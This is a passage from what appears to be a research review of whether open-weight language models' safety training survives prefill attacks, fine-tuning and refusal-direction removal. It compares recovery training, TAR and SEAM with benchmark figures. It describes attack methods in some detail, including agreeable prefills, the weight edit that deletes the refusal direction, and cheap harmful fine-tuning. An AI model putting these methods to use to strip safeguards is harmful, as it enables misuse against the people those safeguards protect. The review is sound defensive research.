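Bach and colleagues tested recovery training separately and also tested their own method. At positions inside harmful answers, their method penalises tokens that the unaligned base model favours more than the aligned model does. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each model on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and measured how often the model failed to refuse direct harmful requests. The first figure in each pair below is for the model as its developer released it, and the second is for the version with the extra training.

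| Model and extra training | Prefill attack, no fine-tuning | Direct requests after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, recovery training | 23.0% → 0.8% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, token penalty | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token penalty | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, token penalty | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, token penalty | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

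Here too, training aimed at the later parts of a response gave some protection against benign fine-tuning. It roughly halved the failures on the three newer models, a smaller improvement than on Llama-2. Qwen-3 was the most vulnerable to prefills before the extra training and the least affected by fine-tuning, so vulnerability to one attack did not reliably predict vulnerability to the other.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra training on 256 "safety augmentation" samples, after which neither model gave any harmful responses on the 330 instructions. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. In all four combinations, the models with the extra safety training became more harmful than those without it. The difference was largest for Llama on Alpaca, where attack success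 was 85.7% with the extra training and 75.4% without. The samples match the recovery data of Qi and colleagues in name and number, but Guo and colleagues do not describe them as responses that start harmfully. If they were ordinary refusals, the experiment shows only that a perfect safety score before fine-tuning is little evidence of safety afterwards.

Their fine-tuning was also harsh enough to lower the original Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, which most users would notice. With LoRA instead of full training, attack success on that model was only 2.4% after the same 100 examples, and its general knowledge barely changed. Bach and colleagues used LoRA, which may be one reason their models held up better. It can't be the only reason, because the extra safety training again made Llama more vulnerable. Under LoRA, it raised attack success from 2.4% to 24.5%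 on Llama, although it lowered it from 4.5% to 0.1% on Qwen.

### What happens to prefilled requests

All of these tests put the harmful request to the fine-tuned model directly. Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B still recovered from harmful openings after fine-tuning. Given a prefill of 100 harmful tokens, the model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and about 10% of the time after 50 steps of training on Alpaca. The data were harmless and the training was mild, with LoRA and a low learning rate.

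This seems to contradict the 2.1% that Qi and colleagues measured after training on dialogue summaries, but both results could hold for the same model. The recovery examples without a harmful opening strengthen the first words of a refusal, which are almost all that a direct request tests. The examples with a harmful opening teach the model to break off partway through an answer, which is what a prefill tests. Benign fine-tuning could remove the recovery behaviour but leave the refusal opening intact. The model would then look safe in tests that use only direct requests.

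Recovery would be the more fragile of the two if instruction training conflicts with it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A few hundred examples of responses that change course unnaturally partway through may not build a habit strong enough to survive further instruction training.

Bach and colleagues found a similar split in models without recovery training. They fine-tuned models on Dolly using SaLoRA and Safe LoRA, two methods that restrict weight changes to preserve safety. The resulting models still refused at least 89% of direct requests, but prefill attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time after SaLoRA and 73.4% after Safe LoRA, up from 47.4% before fine-tuning.

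None of these studies tested the same recovery-trained model on both direct requests and prefills after the same fine-tuning. Qi's and Zhang's experiments also differ in model, data and refusal scoring, any of which could account for part of the difference in their results. Testing one model at regular intervals during fine-tuning, with direct requests and with prefills of several lengths, would settle the question and take little compute.

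Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but their linear probe still caught over 99% of responses with 100 harmful tokens after 1,000 steps of benign training, and about 90% after training on harmful data. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that the score for refusal survives but the score for compliance overtakes it. However, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the probe. If a short run of harmless training removes most of a model's resistance to prefills, an attacker can do that training first, so recovery training cannot be relied on to protect an open model even against prefills.

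### Why depth does not stop retraining

Recovery training minimises a loss, $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$, at the weights $\theta$ that the developer releases. Suppose that someone's later training changes these weights by $\Delta$. For small changes, the loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\mathrm{rec}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\mathrm{rec}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\mathrm{rec}}(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

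where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Successful recovery training makes the first two terms small. Nothing in its objective makes the third term small, and nothing controls the loss further away, where the approximation fails. TAR differs on exactly this point, because it evaluates its loss at weights that a simulated attacker has already changed.

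How much safety a model loses depends strongly on the direction in which its weights change. *AsFT* (2025) defines an alignment direction by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's. The model stays safe after large changes along this direction but only after small ones along harmful directions, a shape the paper calls a narrow safety basin. Recovery training isn't designed to widen this basin, though in principle it could.

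*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning can still damage alignment, even though a model has billions of weights and most directions of change have nothing to do with refusal. The first updates may avoid the directions that affect refusal, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. If the bend is treated as a steady acceleration, the distance moved in a sensitive direction grows with the square of time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the length of such training would therefore multiply the damage by 16, while the approximation holds.

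A flat loss at the released weights doesn't guarantee robustness to fine-tuning either. Guo and colleagues measured how much small weight changes affect the log-probability of a refusal. Training on their larger safety dataset, which has about 10,000 examples, reduced this sensitivity by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised attack success from zero to 59.6%. The loss is probably flat partly because the model is confident, since confident predictions have small gradients regardless of how the model would respond to training towards a different token.

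Fine-tuning on harmful data counteracts recovery training more directly, because it is close to the same training in reverse. The attacker's loss on a harmful answer $h$ of $T$ tokens has one term, $-\log p_\theta(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})$, for each token, and each term trains the model to continue the harmful answer so far. A single training example therefore contains a prefill of every length from zero to $T-1$, with the harmful continuation as the target. Recovery training uses the same contexts with a refusal as the target, but it covers one randomly chosen length at a time instead of all of them in one step.

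Fine-tuning on harmful answers also produces the strongest training signal where the protection is best. If recovery training has made a harmful token very unlikely at position 50, the attacker's loss has a large gradient there. Training on that token therefore works directly to remove the protection, which an attacker who only prefills has to get past without changing the weights. Harmless datasets contain no harmful answers, so training on them affects the protection at these positions only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share. This would explain why recovery training helped so much more against the harmless datasets than against the harmful ones.

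### A toy calculation

A deliberately simple case shows how little depth might be worth against an attacker who trains on harmful answers. Suppose that at some position in a response the model can only refuse or continue harmfully. Let the refusal margin $m$ be the log-odds of refusing, so that the probability of refusal is

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The attacker's loss at this position is $-\log(1-\sigma(m))$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)$. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the margin, each step of training changes it to

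$$m - \sigma(m).$$

A margin of 5 means that the model refuses 99.3% of the time. The attack then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Refusal margin | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 4.01 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 3.02 | 95.4% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 88.8% |
| 4 | 1.18 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 60.3% |
| 6 | −0.19 | 45.4% |

At the sixth step the margin falls below zero, and the harmful continuation becomes the more likely one.

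Now suppose that recovery training has given the model a second protected position, later in the response, with the same margin of 5. If an attacker uses a prefill to skip the first position, the model still refuses at the second with a probability of 99.3%. However, the second position gives no added protection against fine-tuning. The harmful answer contributes a separate term to the loss for each position, so both margins shrink as in the table and fall below zero after six steps, as would the margins at a hundred protected positions.

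A larger starting margin helps much more against repeated sampling than against fine-tuning. In this toy case, raising the margin to 10 makes the model refuse 99.995% of the time, and the chance of sampling a harmful continuation is about 150 times lower than before. But an attacker who can train the model needs only eleven steps instead of six.

The steps here are arbitrary units, so it is a coincidence that attack success in the experiment of Qi and colleagues also rose to nearly its final level in six steps. The toy model also gives every position its own margin, whereas a real model computes all of them from shared weights. Lowering the margin at one position might lower the others too, which would speed up the attack, or the changes might interfere with each other and slow it down. A real attacker also needs the harmful behaviour to carry over from the training requests to new ones.

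The toy model wrongly predicts that depth gives no protection. Recovery training reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 55.2%. A larger margin at the first token can't explain this within the toy model, because the real attack made 25 passes through the data, or about 40 to 50 steps, and on the model's scale any plausible margin would have disappeared by then. Shared weights may explain the reduction. The scoring may also explain it, since Qi and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores, and a response that began harmfully and then faltered might have scored lower. Their figures for the recovery-trained model come from the end of the attack, so we can't tell whether attack success had levelled off at 55.2% or was still rising.

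## Does training against fine-tuning protect against prefills?

Recovery training, which targets prefills, gives only limited protection against fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training targets fine-tuning, and its developers don't claim that it protects against prefills. Tamirisa and colleagues state that TAR addresses only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who attack it through the request, and they suggest defending against both as future work. Wang and colleagues define the attack SEAM should withstand as supervised fine-tuning on harmful data by someone who has the weights. But that attacker would probably try a prefill first, because it takes no training.

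TAR's own results gave an early reason for doubt. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks written into the request succeeded 31.4% of the time against the refusal version of TAR, compared with 14.7% against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Representation rerouting, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original directions, had the lowest attack success rate before fine-tuning (1.4%) and the highest after it (84.8%). Tamirisa and colleagues write that they did not prioritise the rate before fine-tuning.

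The version of TAR that restricts biological knowledge had similar problems. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it with its weights unchanged. Without any attack, the first release gave harmful answers to 29.9% of HEx-PHI requests and the second to 18.8%, compared with 4.3% for the original model. They suggest that the new training made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. In the first release, the restricted knowledge was also easy to reach. Putting multiple-choice questions into the model's standard chat format and reading its full answers raised accuracy from about 25%, the level of guessing, to over 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to biology text in the data meant to preserve only ordinary abilities. The second release, trained without that text, did not have this weakness.

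### One generic prefill

Kuo and colleagues tested prefills directly, applying TAR and SEAM to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and to Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 2 billion. They trained both defences themselves on the same public preference data, and their version of TAR simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. The prefill was always the same short phrase, which expressed agreement to help and started a list of ideas. A judge model classified each response as harmful or not.

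The table shows attack success on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, first without and then with the prefill.

| Model | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 15% → 30% | 5% → 14% | 4% → 3% |
| Llama 3B | 16% → 37% | 3% → 20% | 6% → 3% |
| Llama 8B | 13% → 20% | 2% → 6% | 5% → 9% |
| Qwen, 1–2B | 30% → 27% | 1% → 34% | 1% → 2% |
| Gemma 1B | 6% → 20% | 7% → 16% | 5% → 4% |

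The prefill had a small effect on the 8B model. Both defended versions gave fewer harmful responses with the prefill than the undefended model gave without it. SEAM did much worse on the 3B model, where the prefill raised its rate of harmful responses from 3% to 20%, while TAR's rate fell from 6% to 3%. Differences of a few points mean little here, since the paper has two sets of results for SEAM on the 1B Llama model, and the rate without an attack is 5% in one and 0% in the other.

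SEAM failed most clearly on Qwen. It cut harmful responses from 30% to 1% without the prefill, but with the prefill the defended model gave more harmful responses than the undefended one. Almost all the safety SEAM added to this model was therefore in the opening of the response, as one would expect from shallow alignment.

The 8B results look worse on the other two sets of requests. On AdvBench, the prefill raised the rate from 0% to 7% for SEAM, from 4% to 13% for TAR, and from 5% to 10% for the undefended model. On HarmBench, SEAM's rate rose from 1% to 10%, close to the undefended model's 11%. TAR's rate was 29% without the prefill and 27% with it, so its main problem there was that it often complied without any attack.

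These tests provide little evidence about prefill robustness in the sense defined earlier, because the prefill was weak. It raised the undefended 8B model's rate on BeaverTails only from 13% to 20%, and it slightly lowered the rate on Qwen. Struppek and colleagues found that even models with strengthened safeguards remain exploitable, particularly with openings tailored to the model. TAR's 3% rate on the 3B model shows that it resists one weak opening, but a stronger one might succeed far more often.

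No published study appears to have tested TAR or SEAM with long prefills, or with openings tailored to the defended model. The closest is *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which reports substantial increases in harmful responses from three open models, including a Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive safeguard. However, the attack combined a prefill with a malicious system prompt, so the increase can't be attributed to the prefill alone. Researchers could fill this gap with little effort by cutting off harmful answers at several lengths and having defended and undefended models continue them, as Zhang and colleagues did for recovery training.

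### Removing the refusal direction

The large failures in Kuo and colleagues' paper come from refusal-direction removal. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction, then edited the weights of one layer so that the layer no longer responded to it. The table shows attack success on the 8B model after this edit.

| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
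|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 33% |

In these figures, the edit counted as successful on a request if any of 96 edited versions of the model gave a harmful response, whereas the prefill had a single try. The figures therefore don't show that the edit is always the better attack. When Kuo and colleagues tested one edited version, chosen in advance using separate requests, it succeeded on BeaverTails 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, slightly less than the 9% for the prefill.

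TAR's results under this attack are also inconsistent. The attack's success rate on HarmBench is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another, apparently for the same search over 96 versions. On BeaverTails, a later experiment with a different judge gives 83% instead of 26%. If the first judge missed many harmful responses, TAR's low rates under prefilling may also be underestimates.

Even so, the edit shows that the defended models still contain the information they refuse to give. Prefilling a few agreeable words or removing a direction adds no information about the request, so any harmful detail in the answer must come from what the model had already learned. The judges did not check whether those details were correct, however.

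The edit also avoids the loss of ability that SEAM is meant to cause, because it involves no training on harmful answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the SEAM model scored 63.0% before the edit and 61.5% after. A prefill can't trigger the collapse either, because it doesn't change the weights.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a shorter version of the same work, concludes that current defences for open models have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The Qwen result supports this for SEAM. The evidence for TAR is weaker because the prefill hardly worked, and removing the refusal direction can defeat even a model whose refusals extend deep into the response.

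### Why the protection need not carry over

Good behaviour after the weight changes in TAR's inner loop does not guarantee good behaviour after a prefill. The inner loop changes the weights and then evaluates the altered model's response from the first word, so in the earlier notation TAR trains the distribution $p_{A(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x)$. A prefill keeps the weights but starts the model partway through a response, which tests $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$ with $k>0$.

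TAR's loss for refusals makes the gap easier to see. Write $\theta' = A(\theta)$ for the attacked weights and $\theta_0$ for the fixed reference model that DPO uses. For a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, the loss depends on the margin

$$M = \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(r\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\theta'}(h\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(h\mid x)},$$

and it falls as $M$ rises. Here too, making only the first token of $h$ unlikely is enough to raise $M$. Suppose the reference model gives that token a probability of one in ten and the attacked model gives it one in a million. This adds $\log(100{,}000)$, or about 11.5, to the margin, even if the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as ever once that token is in place.

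By the end of TAR's training, the attacked copies ranked the refusal higher in nearly every comparison, at every stage of the simulated attack. But a model could do this and still continue a response that opens harmfully.

The loss does include the later tokens of harmful answers, so training may make those less likely too. SEAM's unlearning loss also includes them, which might explain why SEAM kept some of its protection on the Llama models. But neither method trains on examples in which a refusal follows harmful text. Unlike recovery training, both can make a harmful continuation less likely without teaching the model to stop and refuse.

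A more sophisticated simulated attacker would not necessarily protect against prefills. In AntiDote, a later method by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, a second network learns to generate harmful low-rank additions to the model's weights. This may prepare the model for a wider range of tampering, but the simulated attack still changes the weights rather than prefilling a response.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report some evidence on the other side in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tried 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which various methods had trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the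 best attack that worked by changing the request. If this held generally, a model that withstood fine-tuning would usually withstand the other attacks too.

TAR fits this pattern. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 29% after the best request attack and 36% after the best tampering attack. For each of the seven other methods, accuracy stayed at or below 39% under request attacks but reached at least 57% under tampering. However, none of the request attacks was a prefill, and the TAR model in this comparison had lost much of its ability to write coherent text. The study therefore has no capable model that resists fine-tuning, which would be needed to test properly whether that resistance carries over.

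### Why TAR resists better than SEAM

Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly than SEAM's losses do. To support this, they plotted the activations of 1B models after removing the refusal direction and letting each model write 128 tokens. The activations for harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in the TAR model and closest together in the undefended one. This is weak evidence, because by then the TAR model had refused more of the harmful requests. A refusal and a helpful answer are very different texts, so refusing could have caused the separation instead of resulting from it.

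A simpler possibility is that SEAM did not work well in these experiments. Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended 8B models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Attack success was 76.6% for the undefended model, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. Because SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning here, it is a poor test of whether such resistance carries over to prefills. SEAM's developers reported much better protection, and the different training data may explain some of the gap.

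TAR also reduces general ability more than SEAM does. The 8B model scored 47.4% on MMLU with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM, and 68.0% with no defense. With TAR, it refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%, and the 1B version refused 5.4%. Some of TAR's apparent protection may again come from lost ability.

The damage was worse in the version that restricts biological knowledge. Che and colleagues found that its score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the second release's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and that it gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" These figures don't apply directly to the refusal version, which uses a different loss, but they show how easily lost ability can be mistaken for robustness.

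Lost ability probably doesn't explain all of TAR's resistance to the prefill. The undefended 1B Llama model gave harmful responses to 30% of BeaverTails requests after the same prefill, more than the undefended 8B model did, so a less capable model isn't always harder to prefill. The Gemma model with TAR could also still write harmful answers. It did so for only 4% of requests after the prefill, but for 76% once Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

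## Are these two goals or one?

Training against prefills protects only partly against fine-tuning, and vice versa, but this may only reflect the limits of current methods. The two kinds of robustness could be part of one larger goal even if they are hard to train together. Attacks that don't fit neatly into either category show what the distinction depends on.

### Attacks near the boundary

| Attack | Weights of the attacked model | What the attacker trains | Does prefill robustness cover it? | Does fine-tuning robustness cover it? |
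|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction removal in the weights | Edited | Nothing | No | Only if edits count as training |
| Refusal-direction removal during generation | Unchanged | Nothing | No | No |
| Perturbed activations | Unchanged | The perturbation | No | No |
| Sampling steered by a second model | Unchanged | A small second model | Only the opening | No |
| Fine-tuning followed by a prefill | Retrained | The attacked model | No | Only if the test includes prefills |

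Refusal-direction removal relies on a simple feature of many chat models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model the difference gave a direction, $\hat r$, that largely controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga, and deleting it made them answer harmful ones. Deleting it during generation means replacing every activation $x$ with

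$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x,$$

where $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ points along $\hat r$. The same deletion also works on the weights. A transformer's activations are sums of the outputs of many matrices. If each such matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W,$$

none of the outputs has a component along $\hat r$, so their sum has none either. The edit needs no examples of harmful answers and no gradient-based training. It also did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% on MMLU after the edit and 79.9% before.

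The two versions produce the same responses, but only one changes the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls them mathematically identical but assigns them to different threat models, because one alters the running computation and the other alters the stored model. The definition of fine-tuning robustness covers neither, because it concerns training procedures. If it covered any change to the weights instead, it would include the edited version and, in effect, the other version too, because their responses are the same. Whether an attack changes the weights is therefore a useful label, but it doesn't mark a deep difference in what the model does.

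Some methods are also hard to classify as either editing or training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tests a newer method called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. It adjusts chosen weight matrices so that their outputs on harmful requests resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while leaving the outputs on harmless requests unchanged. It does this without looking for a direction. The method has data, an objective and an optimiser, so it meets the earlier definition of a training procedure, although the paper counts it as an edit because it involves no end-to-end gradient training. Anyone who claims fine-tuning robustness should therefore state whether the claim covers such methods.

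A defence against one of these attacks can leave the other just as effective. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which removes the refusal direction during training and then makes harmful answers less likely in the altered model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART cut the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 99.0% to 65.0%. Fine-tuning succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it.

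An attacker who runs the model can also add small, carefully chosen numbers to its activations. This changes neither the weights nor the text, so it falls outside both definitions. It requires control of the computation, which a chat user doesn't have. Che and colleagues group it with fine-tuning and pruning as "model tampering".

Another attack uses fine-tuning without changing the attacked model. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a small unsafe model can steer the sampling of a much larger safe one. The large model then behaves much as if it had been fine-tuned, but making its weights hard to modify doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can retrain the small model instead. The small model's influence fades as the response grows, so the attack resembles a prefill that the two models write together. A large model that recovers from harmful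 openings might therefore resist it better than most. But the steering can continue past the opening, so unlike an ordinary prefill, it could also suppress a refusal later in the response.

Finally, an attacker can fine-tune a model and then manipulate the request or the response. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on harmful examples that contained a particular jailbreak or style instruction, then used the same wording in new requests. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples led to a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, and adding an innocuous style instruction raised it to 0.7 or more. The increase was less consistent on Llama and Qwen models.

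Passing separate tests for prefills and fine-tuning doesn't establish safety against such combinations. The recovery-trained Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues tested resisted most prefills of 100 tokens until 50 steps of harmless training removed that resistance. A condition that covers the combination has to vary both the weights and the opening:

$$\Pr_{y \sim p_{A(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x,\,c,\,h_{\le k})}\big[J(x,y)=1\big] \le \delta$$

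for every request $x$, every earlier text $c$, every harmful opening $h_{\le k}$, and every change $A$ to the weights that the attacker can afford, including no change.

### Does one property include the other?

This joint condition supports the simplest argument for a single goal. Anyone who holds the weights can write the opening of a response as well as retrain the model, so robustness to everything they can do includes prefill robustness. The formula reduces to the definition of prefill robustness when the weights are unchanged, and to a form of fine-tuning robustness when the opening is left out. Kuo and colleagues reason this way when they note that prefilling and refusal-direction removal both fall within the threat model for open weights.

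The argument holds only for a model that meets the whole condition, and no current method trains for all of it. As Hossain and colleagues describe TAR, its simulated attacker only fine-tunes, so the training covers many values of $A$ but no harmful openings. The simulated attacks also leave out refusal-direction removal, which changes the weights without fine-tuning and still works on models trained with TAR or SEAM.

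There is a less obvious connection, because fine-tuning can imitate a prefill. Suppose an attacker trains a model to begin every answer with a fixed phrase $h$ and manages to change nothing else. The retrained model writes $h$ itself, then continues just as the original model would after a prefill. If $A_h$ is this training, then

$$\Pr_{y \sim p_{A_h(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{harmful}\big] \approx \Pr_{y \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x,\,h)}\big[\text{harmful}\big].$$

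A model that stays safe after every feasible training procedure must therefore also resist a short, fixed opening $h$ as a prefill. The identity-shifting attack of Qi and colleagues is close to this case, since it teaches a model to open its answers agreeably. So fine-tuning robustness in this strict sense nearly includes robustness to such openings, even if nobody tests prefills separately.

The connection is weaker for long openings that contain harmful details about a specific request. To imitate those, an attacker would have to teach the model to write a suitable opening for each new request, which is a much larger change. Real training also affects the model's predictions after the opening. A developer can't assume robustness to every attack when the simulated attacks are only a small sample of what an attacker could do.

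The argument doesn't apply to self-destructing models, because their looser standard allows harmful training to succeed if it ruins the model. Even if every attempt to retrain such a model would ruin it, the model could still, without any retraining, give a full, competent answer to a harmful request when its response is prefilled with a few words of agreement.

There is even less support for the idea that robustness to prefilled responses also provides robustness to fine-tuning. The Llama-2 model trained to recover from harmful prefills still answered more than half of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

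### Do the two properties rise and fall together?

Even if neither property includes the other, the two might be correlated across models, so that a developer could measure one and infer the other. The best-known evidence for this comes from Che and colleagues, who tested 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight methods for suppressing hazardous biological knowledge produced eight versions each, and the last version was a public TAR model. Five of the attacks change the request. The other six tamper with the model. Two of these perturb its activations, one prunes its weights and three fine-tune it. The researchers recorded how much each attack raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

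The three factors that accounted for 89% of the variation came from principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in a table of results. The analysis produced three factors rather than one, and the first separated the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning from all the other attacks. Attacks on the request correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. These results support treating fine-tuning robustness as a distinct property at least as much as they support treating the two as a single goal.

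The weighting also limits what the analysis can show. The analysis weighted each version in proportion to a score that rises as hazardous knowledge is suppressed and falls as ability is lost. This is reasonable for comparing useful models, but it gave very little influence to TAR, the only method that resisted most of the short fine-tuning attacks. TAR's best version scored 0.09, compared with 0.96 for the best method.

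Versions that were vulnerable to perturbed activations, pruning or benign fine-tuning also tended to be vulnerable to changed requests, so these tampering attacks helped predict vulnerability to attacks on the request. Adversarial fine-tuning was more useful as a cautious upper estimate of that vulnerability, since the stronger of its two kinds matched or beat the best attack on the request on all but one version.

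Che and colleagues tested this on an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the secret attack on 60 of the 65 versions, but the correlations were weaker. In a separate test, they used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result of any other attack on the request. Including tampering attacks among the four improved the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average result.

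None of the 11 attacks was a prefill, and multiple-choice questions say little about whether a model would stop partway through a harmful answer.

A second experiment came closer to the question because it measured compliance with harmful requests. It used nine existing versions of the same Llama model, including one trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. Fine-tuning again tended to work at least as well as attacks on the request. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two, but nine models are too few to rule one out. Adding a prefill attack to either experiment would have given direct evidence.

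*INSEP* tests both prefills and edits to the refusal direction. It treats harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and does not test it. The table gives harmfulness scores between 0 and 1 for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. "Best edit found" refers to the edit found by Heretic, a program that automatically searches for an effective one.

| Defence | Generic prefill | Refusal-direction removal | Best edit found |
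|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.002 | 0.608 | 0.862 |
| Booster | 0.200 | 0.432 | 0.770 |
| ART | 0.302 | 0.160 | 0.598 |
| ReFAT | 0.528 | 0.734 | 0.847 |
| *INSEP* | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.171 |

Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while an adversary perturbs its activations, almost eliminated harmful responses to the prefill but left the model highly vulnerable to edits. Its low prefill score may partly reflect worse answers, since about one response in seven was incoherent. Booster, the defence against fine-tuning described earlier, nearly halved the harm from refusal-direction removal but doubled the harm from prefills. ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing when its refusal direction is removed, made the model five times as harmful after a prefill.

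It is hard to generalise even about a single method such as ART, which tripled the prefill score here but cut the success rate of a generic prefill from 20% to 5% in Kuo and colleagues' own test on Gemma-3-1B. The models, prefills and judges all differ, so there is no way to tell which result is more typical. The only defence with low scores in all three columns has a separate term for prefills in its training loss.

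Murphy and colleagues compared attacks instead of models, and found that jailbreaks that worked better on a model before fine-tuning also tended to work better after it was fine-tuned on examples containing them. This suggests that a developer could search for dangerous wording without the compute needed for fine-tuning, and then defend against fine-tuning that uses it. Murphy and colleagues warn that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well on their own. A link between jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning would also not establish a link between prefills and fine-tuning.

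### Is prefill robustness worth having once weights are public?

Protecting a model against prefills may seem pointless if removing its refusals is cheap. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They raise this as a doubt about tamper resistance, but it applies equally to prefill robustness, since an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need a prefill. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on 8-billion-parameter models took about 15 minutes on H100 GPUs, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5.

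Most attackers don't need to fine-tune a model themselves, because once one person has modified a model, anyone can download the result. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models already have fine-tuning meant to disable their safeguards. Struppek and colleagues used such a model in their own study of prefills, generating most of the harmful openings with a public copy of Gemma 3 27B that no longer refused.

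The case for prefill robustness starts from the same observation about cost. Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards for open models can only hope to make harmful modification sufficiently onerous, and the easiest attack determines how onerous misuse is. If $c$ stands for the money, time and skill that each attack requires, an attacker faces

$$c = \min(c_{\text{prefill}},\, c_{\text{edit}},\, c_{\text{fine-tune}}).$$

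Prefilling is probably the easiest of the three attacks for most people. Struppek and colleagues note that it takes very little code and that several providers support it through their APIs. But blocking it makes an attacker's task only as hard as the next-easiest attack. For a popular model with modified copies already online, that may just mean downloading one. The gain could be larger for a new model, or for one so large that few people can run or edit it but many can reach it through a hosted service.

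The formula also shows why tamper resistance has limited value without prefill robustness. If a developer makes harmful fine-tuning cost $100,000 but a prefill still gets the same answers for free, the attacker still pays nothing. A developer who protects against fine-tuning therefore has a strong reason to protect against prefills too, though the reverse argument is weaker.

How much this matters depends on whether edits stay easy. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found no uniform trend. After refusal-direction removal, newer models refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more often than their predecessors. After Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Each search was limited to 100 trials, so a persistent attacker might do better. Still, prefills may be easier than edits against the models that resisted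 most, which would make protection against prefills more valuable.

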